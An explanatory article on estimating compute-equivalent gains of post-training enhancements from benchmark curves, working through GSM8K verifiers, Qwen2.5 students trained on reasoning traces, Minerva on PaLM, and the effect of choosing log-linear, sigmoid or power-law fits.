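# Reading compute-equivalent gains off benchmark curves fitted across model sizes

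## What is a compute-equivalent gain, and why does it need a curve?

A compute-equivalent gain measures how much a technique improves an AI model after its main training, expressed as a multiple of training compute. If a technique has a gain of 5 on some test, the developer would have needed five times as much training compute to reach the same score without it.

The measure applies mostly to large language models, which developers build in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Any technique that improves the model after that is a post-training enhancement. The term covers further training on worked solutions (fine-tuning), prompts that ask the model to reason step by step, access to a calculator or web browser, software that hands sub-tasks to several copies of the model, and procedures that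 generate many answers and submit one.

Researchers test such techniques on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and scores on different benchmarks have no common unit. Ten points on a mathematics test may be a very different achievement from ten points on a knowledge test, and some benchmarks do not use points at all. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted every improvement into pretraining compute so that they could compare enhancements across benchmarks. They chose compute because research on scaling had found a strong relationship between the compute used to train a model and its general capability.

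### The definition

Pretraining compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a model's initial training. A common approximation is six operations per training token for each parameter, an adjustable number inside the model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, applies this rule to eight models that were each trained on 300 billion tokens. The smallest, with 125 million parameters, took 2.25 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The largest, with 175 billion, took 3.14 × 10²³, about 1,400 times as much. The eight form a model family, meaning they share an architecture, training method and training data, and differ mainly in size and compute.

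With a range that wide, charts need a logarithmic axis for compute, on which equal distances stand for equal factors. The step from 10²¹ to 10²² is as long as the step from 10²² to 10²³. Ratios of compute therefore appear as distances, which is convenient here, because the gain is a ratio. Davidson and colleagues define it in four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model with pretraining compute C and no enhancement.
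2. Measure the score p* of a model with the same compute C and the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the pretraining compute that a model without the enhancement would need to score p*.
4. Divide: the gain is C′/C.

All the models should be compute-optimal, meaning their developers split the compute between model size and data in the way that gives the best result. In Davidson and colleagues' toy example, the enhanced model performs as well as an unenhanced model trained with five times as much compute, so C′/C is 5.

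On a chart with score on the vertical axis and the logarithm of compute on the horizontal axis, the unenhanced models lie along a rising curve and the enhanced models along another curve above it. The vertical distance between the curves at C is the improvement in points. The gain is the horizontal distance from the enhanced model at C to the point on the unenhanced curve, further right, that has the same score. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses the same picture to show how better training software shifts the line relating capability to compute leftward.

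To convert the two ten-point improvements into compute, suppose that unenhanced models gain 20 points on the mathematics test for every tenfold increase in compute, but only 5 points on the knowledge test. The mathematics improvement is then equivalent to half a tenfold step, or about 3.2 times the compute, and the knowledge improvement to two tenfold steps, or 100 times the compute. A compute-equivalent gain therefore depends on the slope of the unenhanced curve as much as on the enhancement. Davidson and colleagues warn that a huge gain can simply mean that extra pretraining does little for that benchmark. They add that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an enhancement as useful overall as five times the training compute, since more pretraining tends to help with many tasks at once, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic.

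Davidson and colleagues cite a precedent for measuring performance in terms of compute. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) studied programs that learn to play games by trial and error, and found game scores awkward to work with. In the shooting game StarPilot, an average score of 5 or 10 takes some ability at aiming and dodging, but 15 or 20 takes little more skill, so the score rises unevenly during training. They replaced the score with "intrinsic performance", the least compute needed to reach the same score with a model of any size in the family. A compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of two such quantities, one for the enhanced model and one for its unenhanced counterpart. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that, by construction, intrinsic performance cannot be used to predict how well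 an agent will play after more training. Similarly, neither model's score can be worked out from a gain of 5 alone.

### Bounds from pairs of models

The third step is the hard one, because the scores p and p* come from running tests, but C′ is usually the compute of a model that nobody has trained. For most of the enhancements they studied, Davidson and colleagues therefore settled for a lower bound. They looked for an enhanced model that outscored an unenhanced model with more pretraining compute, preferably from the same family. If more compute never lowers the unenhanced score, matching the enhanced model without the enhancement must take more compute than the unenhanced model had. The gain must therefore exceed the ratio of the unenhanced model's compute to the enhanced model's.

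Their clearest example comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,500 grade-school math problems. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and 1,000 of them are reserved for testing. As a baseline, Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models on the training problems and let them give one answer to each test problem. The enhancement was a verifier, a second model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct. To train it, they had a fine-tuned model write 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. On the test, the fine-tuned model again wrote 100 solutions per problem, and the system submitted the one the verifier rated highest.

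With the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter (6B) model with a verifier slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175B model. Both models had been fine-tuned, so "unenhanced" here means only "without a verifier". Cobbe and colleagues described the boost as roughly equal to a 30-fold increase in model size, which is close to the ratio of the rounded sizes, 175/6. But GPT-3's "6B" model actually has 6.66 billion parameters, and every model in the family saw the same number of tokens, so the ratio of compute is 174.6/6.66, or about 26. Davidson and colleagues therefore put the gain at more than 26. This figure covers only pretraining and excludes the extra compute needed to produce each answer with the verifier, which they estimated at about 200 times the usual amount.

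This pair of models can't show how far the gain exceeds 26. GPT-3 had no model larger than 175B, so no comparison starting from the 6B model could have produced a higher bound, whether the true gain was 27 or 200. A small change in score could also have made the bound much lower. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned models of 3B, 6B, 12B and 175B. If the 6B model with its verifier had scored one point below the 175B model instead of slightly above it, the largest model it beat would have been the 12B, and the bound would have dropped from 26 to about 2. Davidson and colleagues saw this problem, and their method allows the ratio to be used as a rough point estimate when the enhanced model falls only slightly short of the larger one.

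A more systematic approach is to fit a baseline curve through the unenhanced scores at several sizes and find the compute at which it reaches the enhanced score, even if no model of that size exists. In the near-miss case above, a rising curve that passed close to the measured scores would give a gain slightly below 26, while the strict bound gives 2. This point estimate requires a stronger assumption than a pair bound, which requires only that the score not fall as compute grows. The curve must have the right shape between the measured sizes, and also beyond them if the enhanced score is higher than any unenhanced model reached. Davidson and colleagues would use a fit only if there were at least three sizes and a simple curve matched the data well. The published results they relied on often did not meet these conditions, which is why so many of their figures have a "greater than" sign.

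Pretraining research now routinely uses the same ratio under other names. *LeRoPE* (2026), which proposes a change to how language models encode word positions, calls it the "efficiency gain" and describes fitting a curve to the baseline models as the more common way to estimate it. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which compares training algorithms, calls it the "compute multiplier" and joins neighbouring baseline points with straight lines. Both use loss, the model's error in predicting text, which tends to fall smoothly as compute grows. Davidson and colleagues note that benchmark scores, by contrast, can level off or even decline, and they advise treating gains from simple fitted curves with caution.

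### Compute needed and compute saved

The horizontal distance between two curves can be read in two directions. C′/C, as defined above, measures how much more compute an unenhanced model would need to match the enhanced one. One can also start from the unenhanced model and measure how much less compute an enhanced model would need to match it. Davidson and colleagues call this alternative equally valid and note that the two answers can differ.

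The extra compute an unenhanced model needs to match an enhanced one can differ from the compute the enhancement saves, because the two are measured at different scores. Suppose that at 10²² FLOP an unenhanced model scores 30 and an enhanced one scores 40, and that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points without the enhancement and 15 points with it. An unenhanced model needs 10²³ FLOP to score 40, which is 10 times as much compute. An enhanced model needs about 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP to score 30, which saves a factor of about 4.6. Both factors are correct, but the first is the distance between the lines at a score of 40 and the second is the distance at a score of 30. If the enhanced line also rose by 10 points per tenfold increase, the lines would be parallel and both factors would be 10.

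Writers often treat the extra compute needed to match an improvement and the compute saved by using it as one quantity. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* measures a gain by the additional compute needed to reach the same loss without an improvement, then explains a gain of 2 as reaching the same loss with half the compute. The two are equal if the gain is the same at every scale, but there is reason to doubt that it is for post-training enhancements. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that chain-of-thought prompting, which instructs a model to reason step by step, typically helps larger models more. They did not try to model such effects and calculated each gain at the scale of the experiment that supplied the data.

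Later work replaces the single number with a function of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the compute-saved version of the gain as f(C), where the better algorithm needs only C/f(C) to match the older one's performance at compute C. The paper's experiments concern pretraining, but the geometry is the same, and they show how much the gain can vary with the level of loss at which it is measured. They compared the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM network at two levels of loss, after subtracting the part that no model can remove. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Where one of the curves flattens out, the function may have no value, because no amount of compute would bring that algorithm to the other's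 performance.

### What the 2023 survey found

Davidson and colleagues applied their method to fourteen enhancements and concluded that most improved benchmark performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Epoch AI's summary of the study, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gives a typical compute-equivalent gain of 5 to 30 on relevant benchmarks. The one-time cost of applying an enhancement was usually below 1 per cent of the pretraining cost.

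These estimates date from December 2023 and cover the models and techniques of that time. The survey took its scores from other researchers' papers introducing the enhancements and ran no new experiments. It did not claim high confidence in any individual figure, but presented the collection as informative about the typical benefit. Even the typical figure is probably too high, because researchers who introduce a technique have some incentive to report the benchmarks on which it does best, and because the survey kept the pair of models with the largest gain when a benchmark offered several, unless there was a specific reason to reject it. Still, a later estimate falls within the survey's range. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* used fitted curves to estimate a gain of around 10 from early reasoning models on a few mathematics and science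 benchmarks.

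## How is the gain calculated, step by step?

Davidson and colleagues set out the curve-fitting method in an appendix. It needs the benchmark scores of several unenhanced models, the score of one enhanced model, and the pretraining compute of each. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Score unenhanced models of one family at three or more levels of pretraining compute.
2. Fit a simple curve P = f(C), which gives the score P as a function of compute C.
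3. Check that the curve matches the measured scores well.
4. Find the compute at which the curve reaches the enhanced model's score p*, and divide it by the enhanced model's own pretraining compute C.

The compute found in the fourth step is written f⁻¹(p*), because it comes from running the function backwards, from score to compute. The gain is f⁻¹(p*)/C.

Davidson and colleagues allow two kinds of curve, a log-linear fit or a power law. A log-linear fit has the form f(C) = a + b log₁₀ C, where b is the number of points that unenhanced models gain for each tenfold increase in compute. Setting this equal to p* and solving for compute gives f⁻¹(p*) = 10^((p* − a)/b). After division by C, the formula becomes

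gain = 10^((p* − f(C))/b).

The exponent is the vertical gap between the enhanced score and the line at the enhanced model's compute, divided by the line's rise per tenfold increase in compute. For a power law, f(C) = kCᵐ, the gain is (p*/f(C))^(1/m), which uses the ratio of the two scores instead of their difference. Both formulas compare the enhanced score with f(C), the score the curve predicts for an unenhanced model with the same compute. That model's actual score affects the result only as one of the points used to fit the curve.

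### Five students and one teacher

Davidson and colleagues recommended controlled experiments on one model family with and without an enhancement. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to this in *When Does Reasoning Matter?* The enhancement was training on reasoning traces, the long working that a reasoning model writes before its answer.

Their teacher was Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model with a setting that turns reasoning traces on or off. It answered the same questions in both modes, which produced 1.3 million pairs of answers to general questions and another 300,000 to mathematical ones. Boizard and colleagues then fine-tuned the 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B models of Alibaba's 2024 Qwen2.5 family on either the answers with traces or the answers without them. Two students of the same size therefore saw the same questions and the same number of examples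 from the same teacher, and differed mainly in whether the answers came with traces. As in the verifier experiment on GSM8K, the "unenhanced" models are also fine-tuned, but without the traces.

The scores below are percentages of correct answers on open-ended mathematics, for students trained on the general questions. The category combines GSM8K, MATH-500 (a set of 500 competition problems) and AIME (a demanding American school competition). Another language model marked the answers, and Boizard and colleagues estimate its median error at 1.2 points.

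| Student | Score without traces | Score with traces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17.7 | 22.4 |
| 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.7 |
| 3B | 39.9 | 55.4 |
| 7B | 45.0 | 66.3 |
| 14B | 53.6 | 74.7 |

### When parameter counts can stand in for compute

The table lists parameters, but the formula needs pretraining compute, which is usually approximated as six times the parameters times the training tokens. If both models saw the same number of tokens, the ratio of their compute is the ratio of their parameters. If they did not, parameter counts can mislead badly. *UberWeb* (2026), which compares open models by training compute, lists a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 9 trillion tokens at 5.4 × 10²² FLOP. That is more than the 4.8 × 10²² FLOP it lists for another developer's model with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens.

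Qwen2.5 seems to meet the condition of equal training tokens. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), a study of how to train model families predictably, lists 18 trillion tokens for each of the five sizes. (Its compute column is less trustworthy, since it gives the 1.5B model more operations than the 3B model.) Qwen2 would not have met the condition. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) lists 12 trillion tokens for the 0.5B model and about 7 trillion for the other dense models, so going from 0.5B to 1.5B tripled the parameters but multiplied the compute by only 1.75. Davidson and colleagues used parameter ratios in their estimate for chain-of-thought prompting, and stated that they were assuming equal tokens because the paper that supplied the scores did not report token counts.

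The sizes in the model names are also rounded. Qwen lists 7.61 billion parameters for the "7B" model, and ModuleLLM's documentation page *Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct* lists 1.54 billion for the "1.5B" model. The true ratio between them is about 4.9, compared with 4.7 for the rounded sizes. This error is small beside the others in this calculation, so the figures that follow use the rounded sizes.

The definition calls for compute-optimal models, but 18 trillion tokens is far more text than a compute-optimal run would use for models this small. That is 36,000 tokens per parameter for the 0.5B model and about 1,300 for the 14B. Davidson and colleagues point out that over-training only the small models in a comparison leads to an underestimate of the gain, and the Qwen2.5 comparison probably has some of the same bias. Strictly, then, the result is a gain relative to this family as Alibaba trained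 it.

### Three readings for the 1.5B student

With traces, the 1.5B student scored 43.7, which is between the scores of the 3B student (39.9) and the 7B student (45.0) without traces. If more compute never lowers the unenhanced score, an unenhanced student would need between 3B and 7B parameters to match 43.7. The gain is therefore between 2 (3/1.5) and 4.7 (7/1.5). The lower end is an ordinary pair bound. The upper end comes from the 7B student's higher score, which a pair bound does not use.

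To get a single number, one can join the neighbouring points with a straight line, with model size on a logarithmic axis. The unenhanced score rises by 5.1 points between 3B and 7B, and 43.7 is 3.8 points above the 3B score, or 74.5 per cent of the way. The distance from 3B to 7B is log₁₀(7/3), about 0.368 of a tenfold step. Moving 74.5 per cent of that distance multiplies 3B by 10^0.274, which gives 5.6B. Dividing by 1.5B gives a gain of about 3.8. Lines drawn this way pass through every measured score, so the estimated size always falls between the two neighbouring sizes, but the estimate does not use the scores of the other three students.

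A log-linear fit uses all five. Because compute is proportional to size in this family, size in billions of parameters (N) can replace compute on the horizontal axis without changing the slope. Ordinary least squares, which makes the sum of the squared misses as small as possible, gives

score = 24.0 + 25.7 × log₁₀ N.

Each tenfold increase in pretraining compute therefore adds about 25.7 points. The line predicts 28.5 for a 1.5B model, and the enhanced score of 43.7 is 15.2 points higher. Dividing 15.2 by 25.7 gives 0.59, and 10^0.59 is about 3.9, so the compute-equivalent gain is about 3.9 times. Pretraining the 1.5B model took roughly 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and the line reaches 43.7 at 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is the compute for a 5.8B model, a size Alibaba did not build.

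Davidson and colleagues set no threshold for a good fit, so whether the line fits well is partly a matter of judgement. It accounts for 96 per cent of the variance in the five scores, but a figure that high is easy to achieve when scores climb steadily over a wide range. The misses are more informative. The 7B and 14B students lie within a point of the line and the 0.5B student about one and a half points above it, but the 3B student is 3.6 points above and the 1.5B student 4.4 points below. Converted into compute in the same way as the gain, at 25.7 points per tenfold step, a miss of 4.4 points corresponds to a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size is tolerable if the gain is 20, but much less so if it is 2. Working out the margin of error that five scores leave around 3.9 requires a separate calculation, and a curve of another shape would give a different reading.

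### The choice of denominator

Dividing the student's improvement by the slope of the line looks like an equivalent shortcut, but it gives a larger gain. Traces raised the 1.5B student's score from 24.1 to 43.7, an improvement of 19.6 points. At 25.7 points per tenfold step, that is 0.76 of a step, which corresponds to a gain of 10^0.76, or about 5.8. This is about 50% larger than the 3.9 calculated above from the same line and the same enhanced score.

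The two calculations differ only in the denominator. Both put the matching unenhanced model at 5.8B. The procedure divides that by 1.5B, the student's actual size, while the shortcut in effect divides it by 1.0B, the size at which the line reaches the student's observed score of 24.1. The two sizes would be the same if the student were exactly on the line, but it lies 4.4 points below. The shortcut counts this error in the fit as improvement from the traces, which inflates the gain by a factor of 1.5. The 0.5B student lies above the line, so the shortcut understates its gain, giving 1.5 where the procedure gives 1.7.

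A gain of 5.8 also conflicts with the measured scores. It would mean that an unenhanced model needs 5.8 times the compute of the 1.5B model, or about 8.7B parameters, to reach 43.7, but the 7B student scored higher than that, at 45.0. Any estimate above 4.7 for the 1.5B student has the same problem, whatever curve produced it, unless the 7B student's score was a fluke. Working out the bracket takes almost no effort and would have exposed the mistake.

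The 1.5B student's low score without traces seems to come from that one fine-tuned student, or from its test, and not from the pretrained model underneath. If the pretrained model were weaker than its size suggests, the 1.5B student with traces should also score low, and it would be fairer to use the shortcut and treat the student as the 1.0B model it resembles. But the student with traces shows no such dip. A straight line on the logarithmic axis between the 0.5B and 3B students with traces gives 42.6 at 1.5B, and the actual score was 43.7. The same method without traces gives 31.3, and the actual score was 24.1. Five pairs of scores are too few to settle the matter, but they give no reason to depart from the definition.

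The wording of the question can hide the choice of starting compute. In its study of reasoning models, Epoch AI asks how much more pretraining compute OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, a model with reasoning training. Here "more" means more than GPT-4o actually had. If both models came from the same pretraining run, o1's pretraining compute is the same, and the wording causes no problem. It becomes a problem when someone also reads the starting compute off the curve.

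### Where the measured scores run out

The fitted line gives an estimated gain for every student, but only the two smallest students' gains can be interpolated. The 3B student scored 55.4 with traces, while the largest student scored 53.6 without them. No student without traces scored higher than the 3B, 7B or 14B student did with them, so the gains for those three are extrapolated.

| Student | Range set by measured scores | Joining neighbouring points | Log-linear fit |
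|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1 to 3 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 1.5B | 2 to 4.7 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| 3B | above 4.7 | not possible | 5.5 (extrapolated) |
| 7B | above 2 | not possible | 6.3 (extrapolated) |
| 14B | above 1 | not possible | 6.7 (extrapolated) |

The lower bounds shrink from 4.7 to 1 as the students grow because a larger enhanced model has fewer unenhanced models above it to beat, and the 14B has none. The traces don't cause this decline, since they add about 21 points to the scores of both the 7B and the 14B. The extrapolated gains rise over the same three students, but calculating them requires extending the fitted line straight to models of 17B, 44B and 93B parameters, when the largest student used in the fit has 14B.

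The two methods can disagree even when interpolating. For the 0.5B student, the joined points put the matching model at 1.1B and the fitted line puts it at 0.87B, because the line passes well above the weak 1.5B score that the joined points must pass through. The close agreement for the 1.5B student, 3.8 against 3.9, is partly luck, since its matching model falls near 7B, where the line passes close to the data.

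More of the data is usable if we measure the gain as the compute that traces save, which is the version Gundlach and colleagues use. Four of the five scores without traces fall within the range of the scores with them, so we can interpolate four of the savings. If we join neighbouring points for the students with traces, a student of about 2.7B would match the 53.6 that the 14B student scored without them, a saving of 5.2 times. The savings for the 7B, 3B and 1.5B students are about 4.3, 2.4 and 2.7 times. These savings apply to scores between 24 and 54, so they can't fill the gaps in the table, which are at scores between 55 and 75 that no student reached without traces.

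### Why the larger model can still be the cheaper one

Despite the gain of nearly 4, Boizard and colleagues were reserved about training small models on traces. They plotted accuracy against fine-tuning compute and, separately, against the compute used to produce answers. On each chart they marked the efficient frontier, the models that no other model beats on accuracy with the same compute or less. On the fine-tuning chart, students trained without traces lay along the frontier in every category of task. Students trained only on traces never reached it, though some trained on a mixture did. The revised version of the study, *Scale or Reason?* (2026), covers 18 benchmarks and finds that models trained without traces are on or near the frontier in most configurations. Models trained with traces reach it only on open-ended tasks, and only from 7B upwards.

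In the revised study's comparison, the 7B student without traces roughly matches the 1.5B student with them and takes 1.6 times less compute to fine-tune. The same two students set the upper end of the bracket, where the 7B model counted as taking 4.7 times as much compute. Both figures are correct. They differ because the gain counts only pretraining compute, while Boizard and colleagues count fine-tuning or use and leave out pretraining. Their choice is reasonable for people who download a finished base model.

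Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining. Even if each of the 1.3 million training examples had been 10,000 tokens long, fine-tuning would have covered 13 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the 18 trillion used in pretraining. Traces therefore add little to the total for a developer who pretrains the model, but they multiply the training compute for someone who starts from a downloaded model and only fine-tunes it.

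The gain can also help predict which student needs less compute to fine-tune or run. The compute needed to process a token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so if an unenhanced model must be g times larger to match an enhanced one, it uses about g times as much compute per token. Traces therefore save compute only if they lengthen the text by less than a factor of g. For the 1.5B student, g is about 3.9. Boizard and colleagues print two sample pairs of answers from their mathematical training set. Including the trace lengthens one answer from 1,417 to 11,225 characters, a factor of about 8, and the other from 2,806 to 26,747, a factor of about 9.5. Fine-tuning a 7B student without traces takes 1.6 times less compute than fine-tuning a 1.5B student with them, which implies that the 7B student's training texts are about 7.5 times shorter. All three factors exceed 3.9, so traces of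 this length use more compute than the extra parameters they replace.

By the same reasoning, traces should be the better use of compute once the gain exceeds the factor by which they lengthen answers. The gain for the 3B student is already above 4.7, and Boizard and colleagues report that the accuracy of students without traces levels off earlier as they grow, which raises the matching size further. They also find signs that answers with traces shorten slightly faster than plain answers as students get larger. Both trends favour traces at larger sizes, consistent with the finding that traces reach the frontier on open-ended tasks from 7B upwards.

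## Which curve should be fitted?

The straight line through the five Qwen2.5 scores rises above 100 per cent beyond about 900 billion parameters and falls below zero under about 0.12 billion. Scores must lie between 0 and 100 per cent, so the real relation between score and compute must bend somewhere, and anyone who fits a curve has to guess where.

The table lists five candidates. P is the score in per cent, C is pretraining compute, and q is the share of the distance from a floor F to a ceiling U that a model has covered, so q = (P − F)/(U − F). The floor is the score a model would get by guessing, which is 25 on a test with four options per question and close to 0 when the model has to write out its answer. The ceiling is 100, or somewhat less if the answer key contains mistakes. The other letters are fitted constants.

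| Curve | Equation | Compute at a given score | Assumption about a tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | P = a + b log₁₀ C | C = 10^((P − a)/b) | It adds a fixed number of points |
| Power law in the score | P = kC^m | C = (P/k)^(1/m) | It multiplies the score by a fixed factor |
| Power law in the error rate | 100 − P = kC^(−m) | C = (k/(100 − P))^(1/m) | It removes a fixed share of the remaining errors |
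| Sigmoid | q = 1/(1 + (M/C)^B) | C = M(q/(1 − q))^(1/B) | It multiplies the odds, q/(1 − q), by a fixed factor |
| Power law in log accuracy | −ln q = A/C^α | C = (A/(−ln q))^(1/α) | It divides −ln q by a fixed factor |

The third column holds the inverses, which turn the enhanced model's score into the matching compute.

Each of these curves becomes a straight line against the logarithm of compute when the score is transformed, for example to ln(q/(1 − q)) for the sigmoid or ln(100 − P) for the power law in the error rate. Choosing a curve therefore means choosing the scale on which progress is steady. The line is easy to fit by ordinary least squares if the floor and ceiling are fixed beforehand. A computer can search for them too, but that means estimating two more constants from what may be only three or four scores.

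The first two curves are the ones Davidson and colleagues allow. The power law in the error rate assumes diminishing returns from the start, which some benchmarks don't show. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that on two common tests, ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, the gains in accuracy from added compute first grow and then shrink. They chose the last curve in the table because it has this S-shape with only two constants. For multiple-choice tests, they measured the floor instead of assuming it, by averaging the scores of ten tiny models, each trained with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP.

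### Why a straight line works in the middle

On a sigmoid, the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the fraction of the distance from floor to ceiling. This product is largest at the midpoint, where it equals 0.25. At a quarter and three quarters of the way up it is still 0.19, so the curve is only 25 per cent less steep than at the midpoint, and a straight line stays close to it between those points. The curve is 64 per cent less steep than at the midpoint when q is 0.9, and 81 per cent less steep when q is 0.95.

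A sigmoid with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100, fitted to the Qwen2.5 students without traces, implies that going from 50 to 55 per cent takes 1.5 times the compute and going from 90 to 95 per cent takes 4.2 times. A straight line fitted to the same scores gives about 1.6 times for both steps, so its error is much larger near the ceiling.

If the true curve is S-shaped, fitting a straight line can make the estimated gain too low or too high. A line fitted to the steep middle and extended towards the ceiling underestimates the compute needed for the last few points, so the gain comes out too low. A line fitted near the floor, where the curve has barely begun to rise, is too shallow. Extending it upwards overestimates the compute needed to match the score, so the gain comes out too high.

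### The Qwen2.5 students again

Refitting the five scores without traces shows how much this matters in practice. The students had to write out their answers, so a floor of 0 is reasonable, and 100 is the natural first guess for the ceiling. Least squares on ln(P/(100 − P)) gives

score = 100/(1 + (9.8/N)^0.52),

where N is again the number of parameters in billions, which stands in for compute.

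The 1.5B student scored 43.7 with traces, which gives odds of 43.7/56.3 = 0.776. Raising the odds to the power 1/0.52 and multiplying by 9.8 gives a matching model of about 6B. Dividing that size by 1.5 gives a gain of 4.0, compared with 3.9 from the straight line. For the 14B student, which scored 74.7, the same steps give a matching model of 78B and a gain of 5.6, compared with 6.7 from the line.

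The sigmoid gives the lower gain for the 14B student, even though it flattens out at high scores, because most of the climb from 54 to 75 is on its steep stretch. It is steepest at 50 per cent, where it rises by 30 points per tenfold step, compared with 25.7 for the line. The sigmoid implies more compute than the line only above a score of about 82. Reaching 95 would take a model of about 2,800B on the sigmoid and one of 570B on the line.

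Two curves may agree by chance, so the next table adds the other three and a second sigmoid with its ceiling at 80 instead of 100. The typical miss is the root-mean-square distance between a curve and the five measured scores.

| Curve | Typical miss (points) | Gain, 1.5B student | Gain, 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law in the score | 3.4 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Sigmoid, ceiling 100 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
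| Log-linear | 2.7 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| Power law in log accuracy | 2.6 | 3.8 | 11 |
| Sigmoid, ceiling 80 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 24 |
| Power law in the error rate | 3.1 | 3.6 | 36 |

The choice of curve greatly affects the gain only when the matching model lies beyond the data. The 14B student's matching model does, and its six gains run from 2.2 to 36. The 1.5B student's matching model lies between the 3B and 7B students, and its six gains run from 3.6 to 4.3.

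How well the curves fit does not help much in choosing among them. Four of the six miss the scores by almost the same amount, yet their gains for the 14B student range from 5.6 to 24. The sigmoid with a ceiling of 80 fits slightly better, but differences of a tenth or two of a point are far smaller than the misses, so they are no reason to believe in that ceiling. If the ceiling were 74, no amount of compute would bring an unenhanced model to 74.7, and the gain would be undefined.

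The power law in the score, one of the two curves that Davidson and colleagues allow, can be ruled out on other grounds, even though it misses the scores by only a few points on average. It overshoots the largest student's score by 3.5 points, and as a result it gives the 3B student a gain of 4.3, below that student's pair bound of 4.7.

### Gains of a thousand and a million

Davidson and colleagues faced the same difficulty on a much larger scale. One of the enhancements in their survey was Minerva, a set of PaLM models that Google researchers had fine-tuned on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers, processed to preserve the mathematical notation. A second enhancement, majority voting, has the model answer each question many times and submits the most common answer. The unenhanced family consisted of three PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. All three were trained on 780 billion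 tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their size.

Davidson and colleagues fitted a log-linear curve to PaLM's scores on four benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), OCWCourses (university course problems), GSM8K and the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The curves gave these gains:

| Benchmark | Gain from fine-tuning alone | Gain with majority voting added |
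|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM | 5 | 12 |

They called some of these estimates implausibly high and suspected that a log-linear curve did not capture how scores really grow.

The benchmarks with small gains are also the ones where measured scores constrain the curve. On GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, the 62B Minerva model scored slightly below PaLM 540B, which used about nine times as much compute. The gain from fine-tuning alone must therefore be less than a factor of 9, and the fitted value of 5 is below that limit.

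On MATH, the 8B Minerva model outscored PaLM 540B. The measured scores therefore support a gain above 67, the ratio of the two sizes, but set no upper limit. Any larger estimate relies on extrapolating the fitted line. Even for the smallest Minerva model, a gain of 1,700 implies that PaLM would need about 25 times the compute of its largest model to match the score. A gain of 1,200,000 implies about 18,000 times that model's compute, or roughly 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

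A modest bend in the curve would change these figures greatly. Suppose the line is right up to the 540B model and unenhanced scores then rise twice as steeply. The first factor of 67 in each gain stays the same, but the remaining factor shrinks to its square root. The gain of 1,700 becomes about 340, and the gain of 1,200,000 about 9,000. Such a bend is quite likely on MATH, one of the two hardest of the four benchmarks, because unenhanced models tend to score near the floor on a hard test, where an S-shaped curve is still flat.

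The survey's summary lists a combined gain of more than 2,000 for Minerva on two mathematics benchmarks. No pair of PaLM models can support a lower bound above 67, because the largest is only about 67 times the size of the smallest. The figure of 2,000 comes from extrapolating the fitted lines, so it would be better read as a rough point estimate than as a lower bound.

### Going through the loss

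Another approach is to fit loss against compute first, and then benchmark score against loss. This is possible because loss falls smoothly even while benchmark scores are still close to the floor.

Two studies from 2024 developed this approach for forecasting the scores of larger models. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024), the first step is a power law with a remainder. At a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters it is

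L = E + λC^(−η),

where E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The second step relates the error rate to the loss through

error = ε − k exp(−γL),

with ε, k and γ found by fitting. The error rate is an average over 17 tasks, because Gadre and colleagues found individual tasks hard to predict. With this method they forecast the average error of a 6.9B model to within one percentage point, from models that took a twentieth of its compute.

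Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, turned to single benchmarks. They replaced general text loss with "task loss", the model's error in predicting the correct answer to each question, and let it depend separately on parameters N and training tokens D:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

Their second step is a sigmoid from loss to accuracy,

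accuracy = a/(1 + exp(−k(L − L₀))) + b.

"Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders" uses sixteen small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, to predict the accuracy of a 7B and a 13B model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The average error was about 4 points. On four of the eight, including MMLU, the error was below 2 points.

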